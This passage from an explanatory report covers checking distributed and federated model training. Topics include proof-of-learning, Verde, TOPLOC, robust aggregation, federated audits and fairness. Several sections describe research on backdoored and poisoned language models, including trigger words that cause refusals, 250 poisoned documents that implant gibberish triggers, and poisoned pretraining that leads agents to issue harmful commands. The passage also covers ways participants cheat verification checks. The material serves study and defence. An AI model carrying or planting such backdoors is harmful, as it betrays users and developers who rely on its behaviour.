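A more direct check is to repeat the work with the same starting weights, data and settings, and compare the results. Unlike a hospital federation, a project that trains on public text can do this.

Two participants can honestly run the same computation on identical inputs and still get slightly different answers, because computers round numbers as they go. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips with different designs split large sums in different ways, so they add the numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of Nvidia chips, also lists differences in rounding rules and in the handling of extremely small numbers.

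These differences grow during training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured them for a small image-recognition model, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two separately trained models. Repeating a single step gave a difference of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same order of data, gave about 0.95, so the repeat was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. Checkers therefore need saved checkpoints to repeat short stretches of training.

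Checkers can accept any result within a set tolerance. *TAO* (2025) describes a system for checking a model's outputs with a separate error limit for each mathematical operation. A tolerance lets a project use ordinary chips and software, but a dishonest participant can try to keep false results within it.

The alternative is software that makes every machine add numbers in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe one such library, RepOps, developed at the company Gensyn. It made training a Llama model with 1 billion weights 67% slower on an Nvidia A100 chip and 374% slower on the less powerful T4. As of that paper, it guaranteed identical results only when each participant used a single GPU. It also supported only 32-bit numbers, whereas developers often train at lower precision to save memory. It would have had to be extended considerably for a run like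 Covenant-72B, where each participant had at least eight GPUs.

### Gensyn's dispute procedure

If different machines do the arithmetic identically, a project can hire two trainers for the same job and compare their results. If the results differ, someone has to find out which trainer is wrong without repeating the entire run. In Verde, Gensyn's procedure for this, a referee narrows the disagreement down to one operation.

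Suppose two trainers disagree about a run of 8,000 steps. Each sends the referee short fingerprints (hashes) of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers repeat those 400 steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, and then repeat those 20 to find the step where they diverged. By then, each has redone about 5% of the run. The referee compares their records of that step, finds the first operation on which they disagree, and if necessary calculates it itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

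The referee will reach the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers report the same false result, the referee has no dispute to investigate. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented from the same data centre.

The main drawback is that two trainers must each do all the work. Including the RepOps slowdown, they would together use about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run on A100s, and about 9.5 times on T4s. That may be acceptable for a small job, but independent networks already struggle to gather enough chips for a large one.

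### Checking only part of a run

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, which lets a checker test a training claim without repeating the full run. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used at each step. The checker repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to contain unusually large jumps. It accepts a stretch if the result matches the saved checkpoint within a tolerance. The method can require little extra storage, because many developers already save a checkpoint after each pass through the data.

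Zhao and colleagues later reported that attackers could exploit the tolerance to make forgeries that passed the checks on the largest changes. If the rule for choosing what to check is fixed, a cheat also knows where to be careful.

Zhao and colleagues instead have the checker pick stages at random. The trainer must use assigned random seeds, which fix choices such as data order in advance, so the checker can use a tighter tolerance. They aim to make cheating unprofitable, which is easier than making it impossible. If faking a round saves $10 and has a 5% chance of detection, a fine of more than $200 removes the expected profit. But a fine may not deter a saboteur who is willing to lose money.

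The checkers also need an incentive to do their work. If almost nobody cheats, a checker can save effort by approving everything, and few people will notice. Zhao and colleagues propose a payment scheme to keep checkers working even when there are no cheats to find.

Proof-of-Training-Steps (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025, *Pots*) reduces the work needed for each check. An auditor repeats a training step for only the last layers of a language model and compares the resulting weights with the trainer's. In their tests, the check was up to three times faster than the original training step. The researchers used it to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trainer can plant by secretly altering the training data.

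Checking only the final layer revealed the altered data in most of the models tested when about 10% of a batch was altered. The exception was a Llama model with 1 billion weights, for which the signal appeared only at 50%. This gap is serious because altering 10% of a batch was enough to make that model refuse 56% of legitimate requests containing the trigger, the highest rate of any model tested at that level. Also checking a few more layers improved detection.

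The experiments covered only fine-tuning of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and the method assumes that trainer and auditor have identical hardware. The method also became less reliable when the auditor repeated several steps in a row. Participants in internet training would therefore have to save extra checkpoints between exchanges for an auditor to use the method.

### How many rounds to check

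Random checks can catch a persistent cheat at modest cost. Suppose a checker examines 5% of rounds and a participant fakes 10% of them. The chance that any given round is both faked and checked is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one in 200. After n rounds:

chance of catching the participant = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

This gives about 39% after 100 rounds and 92% after 500. The result depends heavily on how often the participant cheats:

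| Share of rounds faked | Caught within 100 rounds | Caught within 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 100% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the participant cannot predict which rounds the checker will examine, and that every check of a faked round exposes it. If checks miss one faked round in five, the figures for a participant that fakes 10% of rounds fall to 33% and 87%.

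On average, the checker catches a cheating participant on its 20th faked round, whatever share of its rounds it fakes. That is tolerable if faked rounds only waste money, since the project can withhold payment. It is much less reassuring if one harmful update could damage the model, because a participant that cheats once has a 95% chance of escaping detection. An open network also has to stop participants it has caught from rejoining under another name, or require a deposit that makes rejoining expensive.

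### TOPLOC and INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used random checks in its INTELLECT-2 run, in which contributors' machines generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems. A contributor could save money by using a smaller model, stopping early or picking easy problems.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the main defence. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each token it writes. After every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last internal layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. Large values are less sensitive to rounding, so the fingerprint is similar on different chips. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generation because the validator can process all the text at once instead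 of producing one token at a time.

Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and separate digits for the precise value. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much. Honest results had at most 28 mismatched exponents across different chips and software. Secretly changing the model's instructions produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125.

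TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing error measurements from the same experiments, so a test on new cases would be stronger evidence. They also expect small changes to a model or its instructions to be much harder to detect. A contributor could also write the text with a model that needs less computing power and use the correct one only to make the fingerprint.

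*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes further checks for some of these tricks. Validators looked for patterns in the word probabilities that suggest a smaller model wrote the text. They also checked that an answer had not ended at an implausible point. A formula assigned problems to each contributor based on its address and the training step, so validators could confirm that the contributor had not picked easy ones.

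Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%. Validators checked a random selection of submissions, usually within a minute, and the system penalised and removed contributors whose files failed. The checks on scores seem weaker. Contributors ran the tests on code answers on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe checking that reported scores fell within a permitted range, but a false score could also fall within that range.

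Prime Intellect ran the weight updates on its own trusted machines. Contributors did about 82% of the computation, but theirs was the easiest part to check.

### Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware

A cryptographic proof can show users that a machine performed a calculation correctly, even if they don't trust the machine or its owner. They still have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. But Arun and colleagues estimate that making a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. They cite a time of about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small network. At a ratio of 10,000, proving one participant's 20-minute round of Covenant-72B training would take more than four months on the same hardware.

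Protected hardware, which can prove what code it is running, needs far less computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary GPU does the training and a protected processor repeats randomly chosen steps. If the two results differ by more than a set tolerance, training stops. The system also keeps a tally of the small differences it has accepted, so that a cheat cannot accumulate tiny deviations without limit. The protected processor is much slower than the GPU, so it can check steps only occasionally. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the record of a run into blocks, which a customer can check on several protected machines at once.

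As with Google's private-training system, users have to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. Tampering is a bigger risk in an open network if the participant being checked owns the protected processor. A project can avoid this risk by running the checks on its own protected machines, but participants then have to trust the project.

### Correct work on bad data

Even a perfect check of the computation would not show whether the data or instructions were good. If an auditor had repeated Site 48's training in the brain-tumour federation, using the same wrongly outlined scans, the auditor's results would have matched the site's.

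Gauntlet measures whether an update helps, but it has a similar limit. It rewards participants for improving the model's predictions of text the project has chosen. If that text contained false medical advice, an honest participant that trained on it would be paid, and one that filtered the advice out might score worse. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the honest participant had followed the training recipe exactly, but someone would still have to read the data and judge the recipe.

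## Harmful contributions and the defences against them

Some participants may try to damage the shared model by corrupting the data or updates it learns from, which is called poisoning. An attacker may want the model to perform badly in general, or only in circumstances the attacker has chosen.

Routine tests will reveal sabotage that lowers a model's overall performance, such as an update that makes a tumour model worse at finding tumours. The coordinator can then go back to an earlier checkpoint, but may still not know whom to exclude. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that monitoring performance can reveal this kind of attack without identifying the attacker.

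A backdoor is much harder to notice, because ordinary tests almost never contain the trigger, such as an unusual word, that sets off the hidden behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text with and without a backdoor. At the largest size, 4 billion weights, the backdoored models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

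### How realistic the attacks are

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments, dating back to at least 2020, in which malicious participants planted backdoors in federated models that otherwise worked normally. Many of these experiments gave the attacker advantages that a real one would rarely have, such as control of 20% to 50% of the participants or a guaranteed place in every round. If a coordinator picks 10 of 100 participants at random for each round, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four of the ten.

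Chen and colleagues repeated six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions, with randomly selected participants, 1% to 10% of them malicious, uneven data and unreliable connections. Several attacks worked well on images and text. On tabular data, most did poorly on one dataset, although one attack was consistently effective. Some attacks succeeded only briefly, or reduced the model's ordinary accuracy enough that a coordinator would have noticed. The researchers conclude that backdoors are still a real threat, but less reliable than earlier work suggested.

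Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, had reached a similar conclusion about attacks that lower quality. They point out that controlling 25% of participants, as some studies assumed, would mean controlling about 250 million phones for Gboard. The team, which included two Google researchers, tested far smaller shares against plain averaging. When 0.1% of participants trained on bad data, accuracy on a handwriting task fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. Deliberately harmful updates did more damage, lowering accuracy to 73.4% when only 0.01% of participants sent them. That share would still be 100,000 phones in a service with a billion users.

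These results are less reassuring for small groups. About 17 participants contributed to each round of Covenant-72B, so one malicious participant would have been about 6% of the contributors to a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found, however, that bad data had no effect in small federations of institutions. They also argue that deliberately harmful updates are unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. This argument is plausible for hospitals, although a contract does not stop an intruder who takes over a hospital's server. It does not apply to a network that anyone may join.

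Dividing the model among participants does not remove the risk either. In an April 2026 experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, a participant holding one part of a small language model planted hidden behaviour that often survived later safety training.

Published success rates are a poor guide to the danger in any particular system. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *BackFed* that attacks and defences are hard to compare because of differing test conditions, programming errors and unrealistic assumptions.

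### Limiting and filtering updates

The usual defence is to replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that gives extreme updates less influence. Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 11 to one weight. Their average is 15 ÷ 5 = 3.0, about three times what any of the first four proposed.

The simplest remedy is a limit on the size of each update, like the cap used in differential privacy. The coordinator shrinks any update that exceeds it:

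limited update = update × (limit ÷ size of update)

With a limit of 2, the 11 becomes 2 and the mean falls to 1.2. In a real model, the coordinator measures the size of the update across all the weights and shrinks every change in the same proportion. The scaling of updates in Covenant-72B was a version of this.

The median is the middle value when the proposals are sorted from lowest to highest. Here the sorted proposals are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 11, so the median is 1.0. The coordinator calculates a separate median for each weight.

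The trimmed mean leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If the coordinator drops one from each end, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 remain, and their mean is about 1.03.

Outlier rejection compares whole updates and discards any that are far from the others. A well-known rule called Krum keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours, which in this case is 1.0.

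Shejwalkar and colleagues compared these rules on an image-recognition task with 1,000 participants whose data differed. The results show how much each rule reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

| Rule | Result in the example | Accuracy with uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.0 | 86.6% |
| Size limit, then mean | 1.2 | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 86.6% |
| Median | 1.0 | 84.2% |
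| Krum | 1.0 | 46.9% |

Krum does so badly because it discards all but one update. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%. Both rules compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of participants. A Gboard round with 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs.

Rules that need little computation seem to be enough to protect a large federation against attacks that lower the model's quality. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, with 1% of participants malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings where the coordinator used a defence, and that limiting the size of each contribution protected the model about as well as more elaborate rules.

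Few federated learning systems come with defences against harmful contributions. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All of them offer plain federated averaging, but only three are listed with a rule designed to resist harmful updates. Secure aggregation makes such defences harder to apply because it hides individual updates.

All these rules depend on how many attackers there are. If two of the five hospitals send 11 and the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 1.1, but the trimmed mean rises to about 4.4 because trimming removes only one of the 11s. If three hospitals send 11, the median is 11 too. The coordinator therefore has to guess the number of attackers in advance. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven existing defences against backdoor attacks tailored to each of them. The most resistant defence failed once four participants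 were malicious. With eight malicious participants, the attacks succeeded almost every time against all seven defences, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed high.

An attacker can also do harm with updates that look normal. *Fairis* (2026) considers attacks that make a model less fair to some group while barely changing its overall accuracy. The harmful updates are within the normal range, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum have no outliers to remove. *Fairis* proposes scoring each update directly for fairness, which works only if the coordinator has anticipated that harm.

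### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose that the 11 comes from an honest hospital with unusual patients, and that the model needs a large change to work for them. The five numbers are the same as before, so every rule gives the same answer. The median is 1.0, as it would have been without the hospital, so the hospital has no effect on this weight under the median, and Krum also discards its value.

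The other rules leave the hospital some influence. Including it raises the result from 1.0 to 1.03 with the trimmed mean and to 1.2 with the size-limited mean, compared with 3.0 with the plain mean. Of these defences, a size limit therefore preserves the most of an unusual participant's influence, but it also lets through more of an attacker's update.

The coordinator cannot tell from an unusual update alone whether it is harmful or comes from an honest participant with unusual data. Rules based on the distance between updates assume that honest participants hold similar data, as *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) points out. That assumption can fail among hospitals, which often join a federation because their patients differ.

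*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defences reject honest participants on whose data the model performs badly. It used a form of federated learning that gives these participants more influence by making their updates larger, so a defence that looks for large updates is likely to reject the people the method is supposed to help. In each round, the researchers added four malicious participants to ten honest ones and counted how many updates each defence rejected, looking in particular at the fifth of honest updates for which the model performed worst.

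| Defence | Worst-served honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs (rejects by size) | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA (checks for a plausible mix of categories) | 0–6% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 86–99.8% |

The ranges cover four datasets, with results averaged over seven kinds of attack. Under the worst attack on one dataset, the size-based defence rejected 92% of the honest updates from the worst-served participants. BOBA rejected few of these participants' updates, mainly because it rejected very few updates overall.

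FUSE, the researchers' own method, requires the coordinator to hold a few trusted examples, 20 per category in the experiments. The coordinator calculates the update each category would produce, then checks whether a participant's update could come from a mixture of the categories. If the categories were types of tumour, a hospital that mostly saw one rare type would pass this check, because its update would match a mixture dominated by that type. FUSE also rejects updates that are implausibly large, after allowing for the extra influence meant for the participants the model serves worst.

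FUSE's mathematical guarantee assumes that each category looks much the same for every participant. It covers a hospital with an unusual mix of tumours, but not necessarily one where the tumours themselves look different. Users must also set how many updates FUSE rejects. When it was set up for four attackers and there were none, it rejected honest participants, and the worst-affected ones kept as little as 61% of their intended influence. On a dataset of news articles, one kind of attack evaded FUSE entirely, and in the worst case it rejected 68% of the worst-affected honest updates.

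A federation of known institutions can also set the strange update aside and ask the hospital about it. Staff there can check the records and explain whether the patients are unusual or the labels are wrong. This takes time, and a malicious member could lie, but an honest one gets a chance to defend its data. An open network with anonymous participants has no comparable way to find out why an update is strange.

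### CHORUS: testing how an update behaves

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their system, CHORUS, which they presented in September, evaluates an update by how it makes the model behave, even if its numbers look unusual. It is for organisations that fine-tune a language model together without a coordinator. Each organisation leaves the original model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights of about 80 MB. In every round, it sends its adapter to its neighbours in the network and averages its own with those it accepts from them.

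In the main experiments, each of the 16 participants had three neighbours, and one participant was malicious. It tried to make the other models refuse any request containing a secret trigger word. Without a defence, its neighbours' models ended up refusing 48–63% of such requests on average, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, the neighbours' models behaved normally for about ten rounds before refusals rose, so even testing them with the right trigger would have found nothing early on.

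In CHORUS, the receiver runs two tests on every incoming adapter. In the copying test, it shows the adapted model a few sample questions and answers, one of which pairs a randomly chosen word with a refusal, and then asks a new question containing that word. A model with a backdoored adapter is much more likely to copy the refusal than one with a clean adapter, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. If the model refuses more than 25% of 30 such prompts, the receiver votes against the adapter. All the neighbours that received the same adapter decide by majority vote.

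The memory test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has learned by heart. The receivers collect sentences that the adapted model tends to produce. They then measure how much more likely it becomes to write each sentence after seeing it in an example. A model that already knows the sentence by heart hardly changes. Each receiver compares the result with its own adapter:

ratio = change in the sender's adapter ÷ change in the receiver's adapter

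For most honest senders the ratio is close to 1, because neither adapter has memorised the sentence. The receiver rejects the sender's adapter if any ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the attacker's adapter changed by −0.08 and the receiver's by 1.07, a ratio of about −0.07.

The copying test works from the first round but becomes less reliable as training continues, while the memory test needs a few rounds to collect enough sentences. Used alone, they caught 90% and 92% of the malicious adapters, but together they caught all of them. A participant stops using a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row, and checks the neighbour again later in case it was honest.

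Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS on two language models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, with two sets of training data divided unevenly among the participants. CHORUS cut average attack success among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. An ideal defence, given the attacker's identity, did less than 0.6 percentage points better. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, compared with 34–37% for AlignIns, which rejects adapters for being unlike the others. This suggests that testing adapters' behaviour is much less likely to exclude an unusual participant, at least when participants differ in the kinds of task they train on.

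The results depend on a majority of each participant's neighbours being honest. If a participant has three neighbours, two attackers among them break that condition. CHORUS also caught every malicious adapter in tests with two and three attackers, but the researchers had placed the attackers so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour. They ran each of these tests only once.

CHORUS has also only been shown to work against backdoors that cause refusals. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code, for example, might pass both tests. An attacker that trained its adapter to pass the copying test eventually succeeded, and only the memory test still caught it. The researchers did not report an attacker that trained against both. Training took three to four times as long with CHORUS as without it. Each receiver also has to run its neighbours' individual adapters, so participants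 cannot hide them with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Poisoned data in centralised training

A central developer usually trains its language models on text written by strangers, even though it does not accept updates from them. Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stayed about the same as the training dataset grew. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents reliably made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, while 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and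 the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more harmful behaviours may need more documents. In a separate experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened its effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that backdoors can survive the later stages of training. They poisoned only the web text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. For 93% of test requests containing one kind of trigger, and 11% of those containing another, the largest model issued a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data in these runs, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

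Training over the internet has the same weakness, because Covenant-72B and similar models also learn from web pages. Participants can also send harmful updates directly, which did more damage than bad data in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests. A hospital federation that trains only on its members' scans avoids the open web, but it has to trust records it cannot read.

The main advantage of central control is that one organisation can look for the cause of a problem and remove it. Anthropic, which worked with Souly on the study, considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect the dataset and the finished model. If someone discovers a trigger, the developer can search the training text for it, find the website it came from, and check what else that site supplied. The developer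 can then delete the documents and retrain from a checkpoint saved before they were used in training. Finding a few hundred poisoned documents without knowing the trigger is much harder.

When an internet project trains on public text, outsiders can run the same search. If the backdoor came from a participant's update, though, they will find nothing unless the project has kept the individual updates and a record of who sent them. In a hospital federation, each hospital has to search its own records, and a malicious one would have no reason to report what it found. Even if the federation identified that hospital, it would still have to remove the hospital's influence from the shared model.

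A central developer may also fail to inspect its training data, or keep the data secret so that outsiders can't inspect it. Its own staff could plant a backdoor, and they would know which checks to avoid.

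## Auditing a model when data and records are scattered

An audit checks a model and how its developers made it against a standard such as a law, a contract or a published claim. The auditor needs to know what the training data was and where it came from. The auditor also needs a record of the decisions made during training, access to the model, and data on outcomes for the people the model affects.

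According to professional standards cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems and staff they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors should also receive non-public records, such as incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. A company that trains a model alone can supply all of this, but when many parties train a model, each may hold only part of it.

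| Arrangement | Data and its origin | Record of training decisions | Access to the model | Results for people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, at one site or several | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for its own services |
| Hospital federation | Each hospital, for its own records | The coordinator for the shared rounds; each hospital for its local settings | The coordinator, or any hospital with a copy | Each hospital, for its own patients |
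| Phone keyboard (Gboard) | Nobody can show the text; Google can describe how it chose phones | Google | Google | Google, from combined measurements |
| Internet training, approved participants (INTELLECT-1) | The project team, which published the data | The project team, which published code and checkpoints | Anyone | Whoever puts the model to use |
| Permissionless internet training (Covenant-72B) | The project team | The project team and the validator; participants for their own machines | Anyone | Whoever puts the model to use |

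An auditor who receives a hospital's description of its patients may still be unable to check it without opening the patients' records. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) therefore treat access and verification as separate abilities in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

An auditor's needs depend on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's inner workings each auditor could see, how many test cases it could run, and how large the auditing network was. More test cases and a larger network helped more than seeing the inner workings when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing the inner workings was decisive when the task was to detect a developer that had swapped the model's real answer for its answer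 to another input. Both experiments used small, simple models, so the results may differ for large ones. But if test cases matter most for fairness, an auditor of a hospital federation will have difficulty getting realistic ones, because the hospitals hold them.

### Sending the test to each site

Federated evaluation deals with this by sending the model to the data. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how it works on their platform:

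1. A committee defines the medical task, the labelling method and the scores to calculate.
2. Each hospital prepares its data with the committee's software, which also looks for corrupted files.
3. The hospital downloads the model and runs it on its own patients.
4. A scoring program compares the model's predictions with the hospital's labels.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.

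The server stores the scores and a record of who ran which step, but no patient data. Scores reveal much less about patients than training updates do. The model's owner takes on some risk instead, because every hospital receives a copy of the model.

The coordinator usually combines the scores into an average weighted by the number of patients. Suppose three hospitals test two candidate models:

| Hospital | Patients | Model 1: accuracy | Model 1: correct | Model 2: accuracy | Model 2: correct |
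|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 95% | 5,700 | 92% | 5,520 |
| B | 3,000 | 93% | 2,790 | 92% | 2,760 |
| C | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 91% | 910 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 91.9% | 9,190 | 91.9% | 9,190 |

Model 1 is wrong for 30% of hospital C's patients and model 2 works about equally well everywhere, but both have a pooled score of 91.9%. If the coordinator releases only the pooled score, an auditor cannot tell the two models apart. Even if the auditor also knows the number of patients at each hospital, hospital C's accuracy could be anywhere between 19% and 100%. The auditor could also miss a decline at one hospital. If model 1 improved from 95% to 96% at hospital A and fell from 70% to 64% at hospital C, the pooled score would still be 91.9%.

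Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, warn that standard averages can hide differences in how models perform for individual participants. They recommend comparing several models with similar average scores before choosing one, since the choice can greatly affect a participant with unusual data.

A hospital's right to withhold its scores can also make the pooled score misleading. If hospital C withheld its result for model 1, the pooled score would rise to 94.3%. *FedCF* (2025) presents a method for auditing federated models that lets each participant decide whether to supply audit data, but the method's guarantee then covers only populations like those of the participants that did. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the sites that did not report, as well as the score and number of patients at each site that did.

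Scores from sites with few patients also need care. An accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 patients, but by about 20 points with 20 patients, so a bad score at a small site might be due to chance. Publishing detailed results for so few people could also reveal something about them.

### How much results differ between sites

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) used federated evaluation to test 41 brain-tumour models, all trained on centrally pooled scans, at 32 institutions on six continents. The top-ranked model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions but lower at several, including some that had supplied training scans. The best models scored about the same at any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions.

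The organisers had trouble explaining the low scores because, for privacy reasons, they knew little about the individual test cases. Wrong labels could have caused some of the low scores. When 16 institutions later shared 1,201 cases, an organiser found major labelling errors in 125 of them (10.4%), although removing these cases did not significantly change the results. More than half of the errors (54%) were in the fifth of cases where a strong model agreed least with the labels. A hospital could compare a model's output with its labels in this way to pick cases for its own staff to recheck, without sending any scans elsewhere.

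*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of training models to predict whether intensive-care patients would cope with a lasting reduction in ventilator pressure. The study covered 24,521 patients from five databases and simulated the federation on one machine. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a good outcome above one with a bad outcome, which is 0.5 for guessing.

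| Database | Federated model | Centralised model | Model trained on that database alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU-CRD (208 American hospitals) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MIMIC-IV (one American hospital) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Augsburg, Germany | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Bern, Switzerland | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam, Netherlands | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average of the five | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

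All three methods did worst in Augsburg, scoring about 0.15 lower there than at their best sites. Centralised training did not remove the differences between sites. The study's abstract compares 0.74 for the federated model with 0.81 for the centralised one, but the 0.81 comes from a single test on all the patients together. On the comparable averages in the table, the two models differ by about 0.03.

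Scores also leave out choices about the data that an auditor would want to know about. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues discarded episodes with too many missing measurements, which removed 7% of episodes in Amsterdam and 87% in Bern. They report this and warn that it may have biased the results, but a federation that returned only scores could have hidden it.

Other results are more favourable to federated training. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), federated training improved the score at 24 of 25 centres, with the largest gains at the centres whose own models had been weakest, and reduced the variation between regions of England. Part of this pattern may be chance, because a centre with an unluckily low first score tends to show a larger gain. The method also gave each centre a personalised model,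 so an auditor would have 25 models to examine.

A federated model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports that in a test with 33 sites, federated training raised the average AUROC from 0.535 to 0.617. But the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, generally got worse. A model that gives two patients risks of 80% and 90%, when the true figures are 10% and 20%, ranks them correctly but would badly mislead a doctor.

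Many projects do not look for differences between sites. Only half of the 38 studies reviewed in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* addressed fairness between participating institutions.

### Differences between groups of people

A model can perform equally well at every hospital and still fail one group of patients. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes site fairness, which concerns performance across hospitals, from group fairness, which concerns performance across patient groups. Suppose one patient in ten at every hospital belongs to a minority, and the model is right for 72% of them and 92% of everyone else. Every hospital would report 90% accuracy overall, so comparing hospitals would not reveal the gap between the groups.

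*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compares model performance across groups of surgical patients at two centres. Performance differed between men and women for some complications and was lower for heart, chest and brain surgery than for other operations. The federated and centralised models showed similar patterns, which suggests that much of the difference came from the patients and their data.

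But federated training can make such differences worse. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found that bias in a few participants' data spread through the shared model to all participants. The resulting bias was greater than in a model trained centrally on the same data. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a federated model is as fair as a centralised one.

A single hospital may have too few patients from a minority to measure a gap. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that several auditors test the same model with their own private cases and share only counts. They add up the counts before calculating any rates:

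gap = (positive decisions for group A ÷ all cases from group A) − (positive decisions for group B ÷ all cases from group B)

This gives the result that one auditor holding all the cases would have found. Averaging the auditors' separate results can be badly misleading, as this example shows:

| | Group A: positive decisions | Group B: positive decisions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | −10 points |
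| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | −10 points |
| Combined counts | 46 of 100 (46%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | +22 points |

Each auditor finds that the model favours group B, but the combined counts show a higher rate for group A, because most of group A's cases came from the auditor who found high rates for both groups. Both findings are true, so a careful report would include both.

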